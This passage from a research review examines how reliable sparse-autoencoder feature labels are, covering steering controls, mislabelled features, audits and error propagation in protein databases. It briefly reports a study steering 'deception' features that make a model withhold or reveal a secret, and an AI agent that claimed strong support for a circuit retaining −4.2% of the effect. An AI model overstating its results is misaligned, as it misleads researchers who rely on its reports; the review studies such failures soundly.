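The choice of control matters: the layer 8 feature in Llama had more than twice the effect of random directions, but most of the other features had an even stronger effect. A random direction can be too weak a control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that strongly suppressing one Llama feature damaged 12.5% of responses on control tasks and suppressing three together damaged 20.8%, while a random direction of matched size damaged none. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a stricter control, matching each control direction to the chosen direction by how much it disturbs the model's output on unrelated prompts. The chosen directions, which were computed from contrasting examples and were not SAE features, still had a much larger effect on the intended behaviour than the controls did.

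Comparing features with random directions can also provide evidence for the features. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's personas, 69% to 85% of random directions had no distinct effect, depending on the layer, compared with 21% to 26% of real features. But 5% to 10% of the random directions changed the tone of the text, making it "melancholic" or "soft", for example. Someone who names features from steered output could therefore give a plausible name to a direction that the SAE never learned.

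How much a comparison with other features shows depends on which features are chosen. Lim and colleagues took the two features they considered most central to deception in Qwen3-4B and compared them with all 28 possible pairs of the other eight features in their top ten. Suppressing the central pair made the model reveal the secret string in every case where it had withheld it, while suppressing the other pairs did so in an average of 45.8% of cases. Amplifying the central pair made the model withhold the string in 17.3% of the cases where it had revealed it, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs. The researchers report p-values below 0.001, but by the formula above, the lowest possible value with 28 controls is 0.034.

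These controls also came from the list of deception features, so the result is weak evidence about whether "deception" is the right name. A better reason to doubt the name is their finding that amplifying all ten top features, which should have made the model more secretive, led it to reveal the secret in half of the cases where it had been keeping it.

The list also repeats some features, a naming problem that no steering control would catch. Feature 95840 appears under three names ("secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality") and two other features each appear twice, so the 112 entries cover only 108 features. The names are similar enough to do little harm here, but less similar names would have made one feature look like independent evidence for several concepts.

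A wrongly named feature will pass a matched control if its effect is strong and specific. Lee and colleagues' successful feature might represent patients, people's names in general, or the layout of a medical record. In three of the nine combinations of model and layer, their procedure selected the same feature for all four kinds of data. Someone who had studied only phone numbers would probably have called it a phone-number feature, and would have discovered the mistake only by testing it on the other kinds of data.

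### Repeating published work on an open model

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated parts of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features at each of the model's 32 layers, and automated labels from Neuronpedia. Because Claude 3 Sonnet's weights and features are private, they could check only whether the approach works as well on another model, not Anthropic's own labels.

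Several features behaved as their labels suggested. A feature at layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the drink the model named as its favourite changed from a margarita to coffee. Features for regret, hypothetical statements and lists also matched their labels.

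The coffee feature in the paper's title is a different one, at layer 29. Its label is "references to coffee", but it activates on the letters "coff", in "coffin" as well as in "coffee shop". When the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, its next word without steering was "coffin". With the feature strongly suppressed, the model wrote "casket", a word with the same meaning but without those letters, as we would expect if the feature represents the letters.

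The researchers also listed more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels. One, at layer 1, is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", so an automated labeller can evidently detect this pattern when its examples include both words. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin", so the strongest examples for the layer 29 feature may have included "coffin" rarely or not at all.

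Several other labels failed in similar ways.

| Label | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| the word "Morocco" and its variations or related concepts | Activates on the letters "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals" |
| references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Also activates on exposure in photography |
| references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Activates on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone |
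| references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts | Active on 96.67% of all tokens |

The last of these can be caught without an experiment, because a feature that is active on nearly every token cannot be specific to climate change. A library could flag labels like this automatically by comparing each feature's activation density with how common the labelled subject is.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels can be used to tell similar features apart. Five features in layer 18 have labels about coffee, and the researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. If the labels described real differences, each set should have activated its own feature most strongly, after adjusting for the features' different scales. Two of the five sets did, and random matching would produce one on average, so the labels would have been little help in choosing among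 the five features.

The study can't provide an error rate, because the researchers picked their examples by hand. Its steering results are also weaker evidence than its activation results, since they compare single continuations of 70 tokens and don't include random directions for comparison. For example, slightly amplifying a feature for tennis changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The researchers consider this unexpected, but a small disturbance in any direction might switch a model from one common answer to another. The change from "coffin" to "casket" could be a similar accident, though that feature's activation on "coffin" is separate evidence against its label.

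### Who caught the errors

Moghadasi and Ghaderi caught their mistake before publishing it. Anthropic's researchers did the same by charting a wrongly labelled feature over all 10,000 sums. Ma and colleagues, Ronge and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues tested other people's methods. Lee and colleagues trained their own SAEs, so their results cast doubt on a way of evaluating features but don't show that any particular published feature was wrong. Some of the testing was automated, with Gemini writing the counterexamples for the reasoning features and InterpAgent finding that a supposed technology feature responds to informal French.

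| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a feature's strongest tokens into unrelated text | A feature for a word mistaken for a broader concept | Wrong claims about the feature's effects | Later critics |
| Paraphrase the activating texts | A name that covers texts the feature ignores | Wrong claims about the feature's effects | Later critics, with a language model |
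| Sort the data by what activates the feature | A label for the wrong sense of a word | Whether the feature causes anything | Original authors |
| Remove the feature | A correlate mistaken for a cause | A wrong label, or a cause shared by several features | Original authors |
| Predict the outcome without SAE features | Credit given to a feature for information available elsewhere | A wrong label | Original authors |
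| Steer random directions or other features at the same strength | An effect that any disturbance would have | A wrong label on a feature with a specific effect | Later critics (personal data), original authors (deception) |
| Try new texts on public features | Labels for letters, single contexts or near-constant activity | How common the errors are | Later critics |

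## How often published conclusions have rested on wrong labels

No published study appears to have measured how often wrong labels have led to wrong conclusions. Such a study would take a representative sample of papers that rely on a feature library, relabel the features and count the conclusions that change. The mistakes researchers have already caught can't be used to estimate the rate, because people tend to test features that look suspicious or support a surprising claim. No one appears to have shown that a wrong library label invalidated a paper's main conclusion, either. Such cases may be rare, or too few people may have looked for them.

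### Why the label error rate is not enough

Inspections by hand have put the share of wrong labels anywhere between 4% and 49%, the higher figure being Meng and colleagues' count for features with a clear pattern. To turn such a figure into a rate for conclusions, suppose that each conclusion rests on one feature, and that authors drop a feature whenever they notice that its label is wrong. The share of conclusions that would change if someone corrected the label is then

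$$\text{share} = d \times \frac{s\,m}{s\,m + (1 - s)}$$

Here s is the share of wrong labels among the features that authors pick, m is the share of those wrong labels that they fail to notice, and d is the probability that correcting a wrong label would change the conclusion resting on it. If m and d are both one half, the result is 1% when s is 4% and 16% when s is 49%. Nobody has measured m or d, and the value of s in published papers is also unknown because authors do not pick features at random.

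Their choices can push s in either direction. A keyword search for a rare concept may return mostly false hits. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) instead first uses a classifier to rank features by how well they predict a property of a text, then picks by hand those whose Neuronpedia descriptions clearly match the concept. These features already respond to the right texts, so a matching label is more likely to be correct. However, filtering by description can also drop the best feature because its label is bad.

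Two papers on AI models of single cells show how much such a filter can leave out. Their annotations come from databases of gene functions instead of a language model. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) traces the effects of 30 features per layer, chosen for the quality of their annotations, and acknowledges that the results may not hold for other features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) covers all 4,065 features and finds that eight of the 20 most connected ones have no annotation. That is about what we would expect by chance, since 46% of all the features lack an annotation, although the paper presents it as striking. A study limited to annotated features would still have missed all eight.

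The value of d depends on the kind of conclusion. In Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, SAE features help to choose a small set of examples for training a language model. The method ranks each feature by

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\mu\,\lVert w \rVert}{H}$$

where μ is the feature's average activation on the full dataset, ‖w‖ is the length of its direction, and H measures how much its strength varies when it is active. A version of Qwen trained on 100 examples chosen this way scored 20.5 on a combined measure of performance, compared with 18.9 for one trained on the whole dataset. Swift and Psounis took descriptions of the top features from Neuronpedia, but neither the formula nor the scores depend on them.

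Many papers contain both conclusions that depend on feature labels and conclusions that do not. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 9B classify about two million news alerts as good or bad for a company's share price. Two of their results do not depend on any label. Suppressing feature 111712 lowered the proportion of positive answers from 67.6% to 58.4%, and it raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a portfolio based on the answers from 4.24 to 4.51.

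The explanation that steering reduced the model's optimism relies partly on Neuronpedia's description of the feature as positive sentiment and appreciation. The model had to answer with the letter P for good news and N for bad. A feature that only promoted the letter P could have produced the same gradual shift, in which case the explanation would be wrong even though the trading result still held.

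### What authors do with their labels

The next examples show the range of practice but not how common each practice is. They are not a random sample, and several come from papers that labelled their own autoencoders instead of using a public library.

Some authors correct labels by hand. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, used an SAE to find groups of words that one language model predicts better than another. Claude labelled each group, then checked its own label against the examples. The researchers rewrote labels that were slightly wrong and discarded features whose labels they could not fix, for instance when a label described fewer than ten of up to 50 examples. Correct labels matter here because the conclusion that larger models are better at archaic spelling, for example, depends on what the words in a group have in common. Their description of the procedure does not include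 how many labels they rewrote or discarded. Routinely publishing that number would give a direct estimate of how many wrong labels authors catch.

Others set a minimum score. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, studied when features for school subjects appear during the training of the model Pythia 12B. A language model labelled each feature, then judged the label on five texts that activate the feature and five that do not. The researchers kept labels with an F1 score above 0.9:

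$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of activating texts that the judge accepts, FN the number it rejects, and FP the number of other texts it wrongly accepts. With ten texts, a label passes only if the judge makes no mistakes, which gives a score of 1.0, or accepts all five activating texts and one other, which gives 0.91. If the judge rejects even one activating text, the score is at most 0.89 and the label fails.

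A test this small passes many labels that are too broad. Suppose a judge using one label accepts 90% of activating texts and 30% of other texts. That label would pass 31% of the time. The test would also fail a much better label, with rates of 95% and 5%, 24% of the time.

Sawmya and colleagues then matched the remaining labels to subjects by similarity of wording. The three closest matches for history were "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", and the last also counted towards philosophy. Their finding that history features stay inactive for roughly the first 10,000 training steps therefore depends on classifying these features as history. Their broader finding, that many of the features become active between steps 30,000 and 40,000, would still hold if the features were relabelled.

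Human review can be hard to evaluate without details of how it was done. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT wrote the labels and assigned features to moral categories such as care and authority, and people then validated its work. One example text for a feature in the authority category mentions the Utah Transit Authority, a public transport agency. A single example does not make the assignment wrong, but it is unclear how strict the reviewers were.

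*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses GPT-5 mini both to write the feature labels and to grade how interpretable the features are, and it describes the SAE features it shows as cherry-picked. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses Neuronpedia to "investigate and verify" what its steered features mean. The paper shows examples of steering features on the site, which does test their meaning. Reading the site's descriptions would not be an independent check, because they come from the same library as the labels being verified.

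Two papers by the same researchers at Barclays show how practice changed within a year. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, searched Neuronpedia for phrases such as "credit risk related" and treated the labels in the results as the features' meanings. They also built a tool to reduce invented financial information by looking up outside documents when two finance features made up less than 20% of the model's total feature activity. The paper's text describes one of the two, feature 15354, as "financial news related to the stock market", but its table gives that label to feature 14291, so readers cannot be sure which feature the tool used.

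A year later, in *Beyond the Black Box*, the same pair studied how AI agents decide to call external tools, such as a search engine or a payment system (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). They trained simple classifiers on SAE features to predict whether an agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. The classifiers predicted tool need with 75.3% accuracy on one model and 71.4% on another. These accuracies don't depend on Neuronpedia's descriptions of the features, which the paper treats as a cross-check and not as ground truth.

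Labels still matter to their argument in two places. First, classifiers trained on the models' raw activity did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but the researchers prefer SAE features because people can inspect them, which is of little use if the labels are wrong. Second, they infer from labels about passwords and accounts that the risk classifier responds to an action's consequences and not only to tool names. But their high-risk category includes tools with names such as "modifypassword", so even correct labels would not separate the two explanations. Also, all five of the top risk features in Gemma have labels about passwords and accounts, but only one of the top five in the other model does.

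### The nearest audits

Three recent papers examine the reliability of interpretability research, but none rechecks labels. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers that make causal claims state the assumptions those claims need. For SAEs, one such assumption is that each feature represents a single concept. They chose ten papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* and the transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. None had a section on these assumptions, and six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as the effect of steering, as enough to support a causal claim, and three did so partly.

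A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers and found the same substitution in 19 to 26 of them, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed only moderately, with a κ of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would not show whether a paper has a dedicated section on assumptions. The headline result that none of the 30 papers has one is therefore weak. Lin and Liu state that they chose the papers deliberately and that their counts do not estimate how common the problem is. Whether a paper states its assumptions also does not determine whether its labels are correct.

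Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, also ran the code. An automated evaluator and human reviewers applied the same checklist to 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure in coherence, which covers whether the evidence and conclusions fit together.

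These figures are not rates of false conclusions, because the checklist includes faults such as repeated code, and a project failed an item if any of the evaluator's three runs failed it. More relevantly, 23% of the projects gave insufficient justification for their conclusions. In one, an agent wrote that the results strongly supported its circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the original effect. Human reviewers can also miss many failures. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 that people had identified, plus 51 that they had not.

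Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform for replications and negative results, guidelines that develop from that platform, and records of the evidence behind each claim. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare directly. The case does not involve library labels, but if the proposed records listed the features and labels behind each claim, anyone who corrected a label could find the claims that needed another look.

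### A study that could measure the rate

The study should start from a list of every paper and research post in a fixed period that names a feature library and gives at least one feature a meaning. Limiting the list to work with published code would probably favour careful authors. The researchers would take a random sample from the list and select one conclusion from each item that seems to depend on a label, so that papers with dozens of features do not dominate. They would also count the papers that have no such conclusion.

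They would take the original labels from the papers or from archived copies, since libraries replace their labels. They may not be able to regenerate an old label because, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the exact procedure for generating Neuronpedia's descriptions is not documented in detail.

Two people would then describe each feature without seeing the paper or the old label. They would work from new texts sampled across the feature's whole range of activation, similar texts that don't activate it, and the results of steering. A third person would compare the old and new labels without knowing which was which. The sample would also include some features with deliberately swapped labels and some with well-tested labels, to measure how often the reviewers miss real errors or report false ones.

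Where the old label fails, the researchers would substitute the new one in the paper's argument and check whether the conclusion still follows. Sometimes this takes only careful reading. In other cases, such as a steering experiment that had no effect, they would have to find a feature that tracks the concept and repeat the experiment. The study should count conclusions that turn out false separately from those that only lose their support.

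Suppose researchers want to tell whether the true rate is 5% or 15%. If reviewers made no mistakes, checking 100 conclusions would be enough. The researchers would choose 15% if ten or more conclusions failed, and 5% otherwise. They would be wrong 2.8% of the time if the true rate was 5%, and 5.5% of the time if it was 15%.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which brings the two cases closer together. If r is the true rate, S the share of wrong conclusions that reviewers catch, and F the share of sound conclusions that they wrongly reject, the rate they observe is

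$$\text{observed} = rS + (1 - r)F$$

With S at 90% and F at 5%, a true rate of 5% would appear as 9.3%, and a true rate of 15% would appear as 17.8%. Keeping the risk of mistaking either rate for the other near 5% would then take about 170 conclusions. Estimating the rate precisely would take many more. Even with perfect reviewers, ten failures in 100 conclusions would give a 95% interval from 6% to 17%.

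Bai and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, and often more than 3.35 hours on those written by people. As a rough estimate, at 3.35 hours each, one reviewer would need about 570 hours, or 14 full working weeks, to review 170 conclusions, not counting the relabelling.

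## How errors accumulate when generated outputs feed further research

We have no direct count of conclusions that rest on wrong labels. The best available substitute is to model how errors build up and check the model against a field with a longer record. Biologists have used software to copy protein descriptions from one database entry to the next for about thirty years, and several groups have measured the results.

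### A chain of steps

Suppose a language model labels a feature, a researcher uses the label to interpret an experiment, and a later paper builds on that interpretation. Each step adds an error with probability e, and someone catches that error with probability c. The chance that k steps leave at least one uncaught error is

$$P = 1 - (1 - e(1 - c))^k$$

With e at 20%, c at 50% and three steps, the chance is 27%. The table keeps e at 20% and varies the rest.

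| Steps | No errors caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 18% |

A long chain is not a problem in itself, because ten steps with good checking leave fewer errors than three with mediocre checking. The formula exaggerates the danger by counting uncaught errors that don't affect the conclusion. But it also assumes that every check is equally likely to work, and a reviewer who sees only the label, or only the excerpts that misled the labelling model, has little chance of catching that mistake.

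### Five papers that share one label

Readers tend to trust a finding more when several papers agree on it. If the papers all took their interpretation from the same label, though, they will all be wrong together. Suppose n papers each give an estimate with the same variance, and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent papers:

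$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If five papers rely on the same label and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.8, together they carry about as much information as 1.2 independent papers. Adding more papers that use the label barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. One equally precise experiment that does not use the label raises the total from 1.2 to 2.2.

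Suppose there is a 20% chance that a feature labelled "deception" has the wrong label. If five papers quote the label without testing it, the chance is still 20%. The same is true if news articles repeat it, as they did with the features in the consciousness experiment. Suppose someone then runs the feature on new texts, in a test that 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong labels would pass. The chance that the label is wrong rises to 67% if it fails the test and falls to 5% if it passes.

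### How copying spreads errors through a database

A protein database stores each protein's sequence with an annotation, a note on what the protein does. Laboratories have tested very few of these annotations. When a new sequence resembles one already in the database, software often copies the existing annotation to the new entry.

Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, call the result "chains of misannotation". They published a probabilistic theory of these chains for a simple database in 2002, and the 2005 paper extends it to databases with several levels. Later researchers summarise these models as showing that copying can seriously degrade a database that starts with enough errors, and that accuracy falls as the database grows.

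A stripped-down version shows why size matters. Each new entry copies a randomly chosen existing entry, and the copying turns a correct annotation into a wrong one with probability a. When the database grows from N₀ to N entries, the share of correct annotations changes by roughly

$$\frac{\text{share correct at } N}{\text{share correct at } N_0} \approx \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-a}$$

If each act of copying has a 5% chance of introducing an error and the database starts out perfect, about 29% of its annotations will be wrong after it grows a thousandfold. That share would keep rising with further growth. If one new entry in ten came from a flawless experiment instead of copying, the share would never exceed 31%.

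The accuracy of a copied annotation depends on how similar the two proteins are. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* reports that annotations copied from Swiss-Prot, a human-curated database, were correct for 46 of 47 proteins when the sequences were at least 80% identical. Accuracy was 85% for sequences that were 50% to 80% identical, and 61% below that. The one error among the closest matches probably came from the Swiss-Prot entry, which itself appears to be wrong. The entry's annotation seems to derive from two proteins that are less than 50% identical to it.

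In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) estimated that 49% of annotations copied on the basis of sequence similarity were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the rest. They added errors to a database at known rates, observed how much worse its predictions became, and used the decline to estimate how many errors it already contained.

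### Measured error rates

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, individually checked 7,255 sequences assigned to 37 enzyme families that laboratories had studied closely. They tested whether each sequence had the right sequence patterns and the amino acids that the reaction needs. Three of the four databases relied largely on automatic annotation. The table gives the average share of wrong annotations for three of the six superfamilies (groups of related families).

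| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

The average error rate was over 60% in the worst superfamily. In Swiss-Prot, the rate was at or very near zero for four of the six superfamilies. About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were annotations more specific than the evidence supported. A labelling model would make a similar error if it wrote "cats" when the evidence supported only "animals".

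These rates are well supported, since the method had correctly classified 26 of the 27 proteins that other laboratories later characterised. But Schnoes and colleagues chose superfamilies in which similar proteins have different functions, which makes copying annotations between them unusually risky, and they caution against applying the rates to whole databases.

Almost none of the relevant sequences deposited in 1993 had a wrong annotation, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. The models of copying predict a rise, but a growing share of difficult proteins could also cause one. The clustering of errors is better evidence for copying. One protein was wrongly named "mandelate racemase", and so were 11 very similar ones. Within the enolase superfamily, the error rate in GenBank NR ranged from 0% in one family to 90% in another. Independent mistakes at a constant rate would not produce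 such a spread, so the chain formula with a single e describes this database poorly. However, Schnoes and colleagues could not trace the route of most errors, because the records do not include it.

They later checked a random sample of 111 wrong annotations. Three had been corrected in the database, one had been removed, and the other 107 were unchanged.

In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested one class of enzymes in the laboratory. They made 122 representative proteins, of which 65 dissolved and could be tested. Most of the class lacked the structural unit typical of these enzymes. The tested proteins without it did not behave like members of the class, and several carried out other reactions. Rembeza and Engqvist inferred that at least 78% of the class was misannotated in 2017.

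By 2019, the figure was 87%. The class had grown from 1,058 to 1,659 sequences, but 11 fewer had the typical unit, so all the growth came from sequences that probably do not belong. Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that part of the problem began when researchers misidentified one enzyme and databases copied the mistake to its relatives. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* describes a separate prediction method that did not assign the expected annotation to 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of those from 2019.

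One class can't represent all enzymes, so Rembeza and Engqvist also examined the whole BRENDA database. They found that about 18% of sequences have little resemblance to any tested member of their class, which suggests that these sequences are mislabeled but doesn't confirm it.

### When papers and databases cite each other

*Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces a single wrong annotation through twenty years of databases and papers. The yeast gene DAL3 makes an enzyme that releases urea. Early papers called the enzyme "ureidoglycolate hydrolase". In 1992, the commission that standardises enzyme names gave that name to a different enzyme, which releases ammonia. The next year, the Swiss-Prot entry for the yeast enzyme listed the ammonia reaction, although the cited paper had not mentioned it. Software then copied this annotation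 to thousands of related genes.

Laboratory work did not correct the error. One group studied the related enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli* with a test that measured a product of both reactions, so it could not distinguish them. Another group determined the enzyme's structure, and its paper gave the reaction listed in the databases. The databases later cited that paper as evidence for the reaction. A reader would have found that a database entry and a structural study agreed, but the study had taken the reaction from the databases, so their agreement added no evidence on the question of urea or ammonia.

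Percudani and colleagues settled the matter without relying on the *E. coli* enzyme's name. They gave the enzyme its raw material and measured ammonia directly. No ammonia appeared until they added a second enzyme that breaks urea down into ammonia. This confirmed an earlier group's report that the *E. coli* enzyme releases urea.

The error also affected a later study of a fungus that causes lung disease. The study treated the fungus's version of the enzyme as a source of ammonia and interpreted experiments on mutants accordingly. Percudani and colleagues argue that those results need reinterpreting. They also note that correct descriptions had been in print for years but most databases had not changed, so they sent their evidence directly to the databases.

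The original mistake was in Swiss-Prot, the most accurate of the databases that Schnoes and colleagues tested. A database with few wrong entries can still spread many errors if software copies one of those entries thousands of times.

### Why corrections do not reach the copies

Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, used a harmless misspelling to trace copied text. "Putaitve" appeared in the descriptions of 99 proteins, many of them related. Some of these cases may reflect one team's typing rather than copying, since six of the eight main groups come from a single genome project. The same paper describes a more serious error, a false claim that one fungal protein combined two others, which had spread to at least four later entries.

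Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, traced copied text on a larger scale by comparing archived releases of Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL sentence by sentence. They found 8,355 sentences that remained in other entries after curators had removed them from the entries where they first appeared. They judged about 30% of a sample of these to be erroneous. One sentence, about a protein's role in making part of the bacterial cell surface, remained in another entry for three years after its removal from the original. According to *On patterns and re-use in bioinformatics databases*, 91% of the sentences in Swiss-Prot occur more than once, so a reader who finds the same statement in five entries may well be looking at one piece of evidence.

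A correction can reach the copies of an error only if each copy cites its source. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found that 73% had a structured note of their source. About 10% of those, or 9 million records, cited a source that the database had since removed or merged. Many of these annotations may still be right, because databases also merge duplicates. But the count leaves out records whose source is still in the database but has had its annotation corrected.

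Careful human curation improves the records but takes a lot of work. Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, measured what curators changed in ten bacterial genomes after reading the experimental literature. The curators renamed about a quarter of the 26,126 proteins, and roughly half of the changes were stylistic. On average, the curators changed the annotated function of 13% of the proteins in a genome (range 5% to 23%). This is not quite an error rate, since it includes proteins that went from "hypothetical protein" to a real name. Each genome took between a month and a year of one person's work.

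Machine learning has not removed the need for this work. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) rechecked 453 functions that a published model had assigned to *E. coli* proteins. They found that 245 (54%) conflicted with existing evidence and 42 were uncertain. Of the 166 they accepted, most were already in the standard database or were vaguer than its existing entry, and only three were correct and missing from it. The model also overused common answers. For example, it labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, though none of them resembles one. Similarly, an adapter trained on Goodfire's labels gave a typical-sounding label when it received a direction with no information.

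### What is different about feature labels

Errors spread within GenBank when annotations are copied between similar sequences. Labelling pipelines do not usually copy labels between similar features, so errors do not spread this way within a library. They can spread when papers quote the labels or when researchers train new labelling models on them. Because one model writes thousands of labels, it can still repeat the same error across many of them, and the experiment with randomly corrupted labels did not test the effect of such repeated errors.

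Feature labels are also far easier to test. Rembeza and Engqvist had to manufacture each protein, and nearly half failed to dissolve. Anyone can run a new sentence through a feature in seconds, or steer the feature and read the model's output. Relabelling is cheap too, as EleutherAI's cost estimates showed. However, a similar model that reads similar excerpts may well repeat the old mistake, so its agreement with the old label is weak evidence that the label is correct. A new label is better evidence when it uses information the old one did not, such as steering results or texts that don't activate the feature.

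As in biology, corrections do not carry over to published papers. A library can replace a feature label overnight, but a paper that quoted the old label does not change, and neither do the papers that cite it.

Finding those papers requires a record of what the label used to be. UniProt, the organisation behind Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, keeps nearly all its past major releases and lets users compare old versions of an entry, which allowed Percudani and colleagues to date the DAL3 mistake to October 1993. Feature libraries provide less of this history. On Neuronpedia, the page for feature 4486 in a GPT-2 Small dictionary shows two labels, each with its method and the model that wrote it. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "versions or revisions mentioned within a text", and GPT-4o mini wrote "mentions of software versions or revisions". The labels disagree about whether the feature is specific to software,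 but the page gives no date for either. It is unclear whether the site keeps a history of labels that it deletes or replaces. It offers its labels for download, so other people could archive dated copies.

Schnoes and colleagues recommend evidence codes, short standard tags that record how someone arrived at an annotation. Biologists can use these codes to filter a database for functions that a laboratory has tested directly. Feature libraries could easily do the same, with separate tags for labels written from top activations, labels tested on new texts, and labels checked by steering. An agent that retrieves labels through an API could then filter out the untested ones.

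### Errors carried forward in AI-written papers

No sound study appears to have measured how often an error in one AI-written paper leads to an error in the next. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that later AI systems already reuse papers and reviews. Experiments also show that planted or synthetic text can change what such systems retrieve and the claims they generate. But the review found no demonstration that manipulated papers have had these effects in deployed scientific systems.

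The closest measurements concern citations. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found 38 references to papers that do not seem to exist in 13 of 353 published conference papers. Each invented reference is a new error, so this count does not show whether errors are copied. *GhostCite* (2026) found errors that recur. One reference with a mistake in its title, "Aug-Mix", appears in 16 papers at three major AI conferences, which suggests that researchers copied it from one another. Invalid citations have increased as AI writing tools have spread, but *GhostCite* states that its data do not establish the cause.

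People were copying references long before language models. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on a manuscript-checking tool, cites a 2003 estimate that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. It also cites a 2017 review in which 14.5% of quotations misreported their source. If each retelling of a finding carried that risk and nobody checked, a finding retold three times would have a 37% chance of being misreported at least once.

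Two of the sources above contain small examples. *sciwrite-lint* describes the recurring reference in *GhostCite* as "fabricated", although *GhostCite* reports only a wrong title. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a review, credits Schnoes and colleagues with finding errors in up to 80% of some enzyme superfamilies. They found rates above 80% in ten individual families, but the highest average for a superfamily was 63%. Both mistakes could have happened without AI, and a reader could find either one in a few minutes by checking the original paper.
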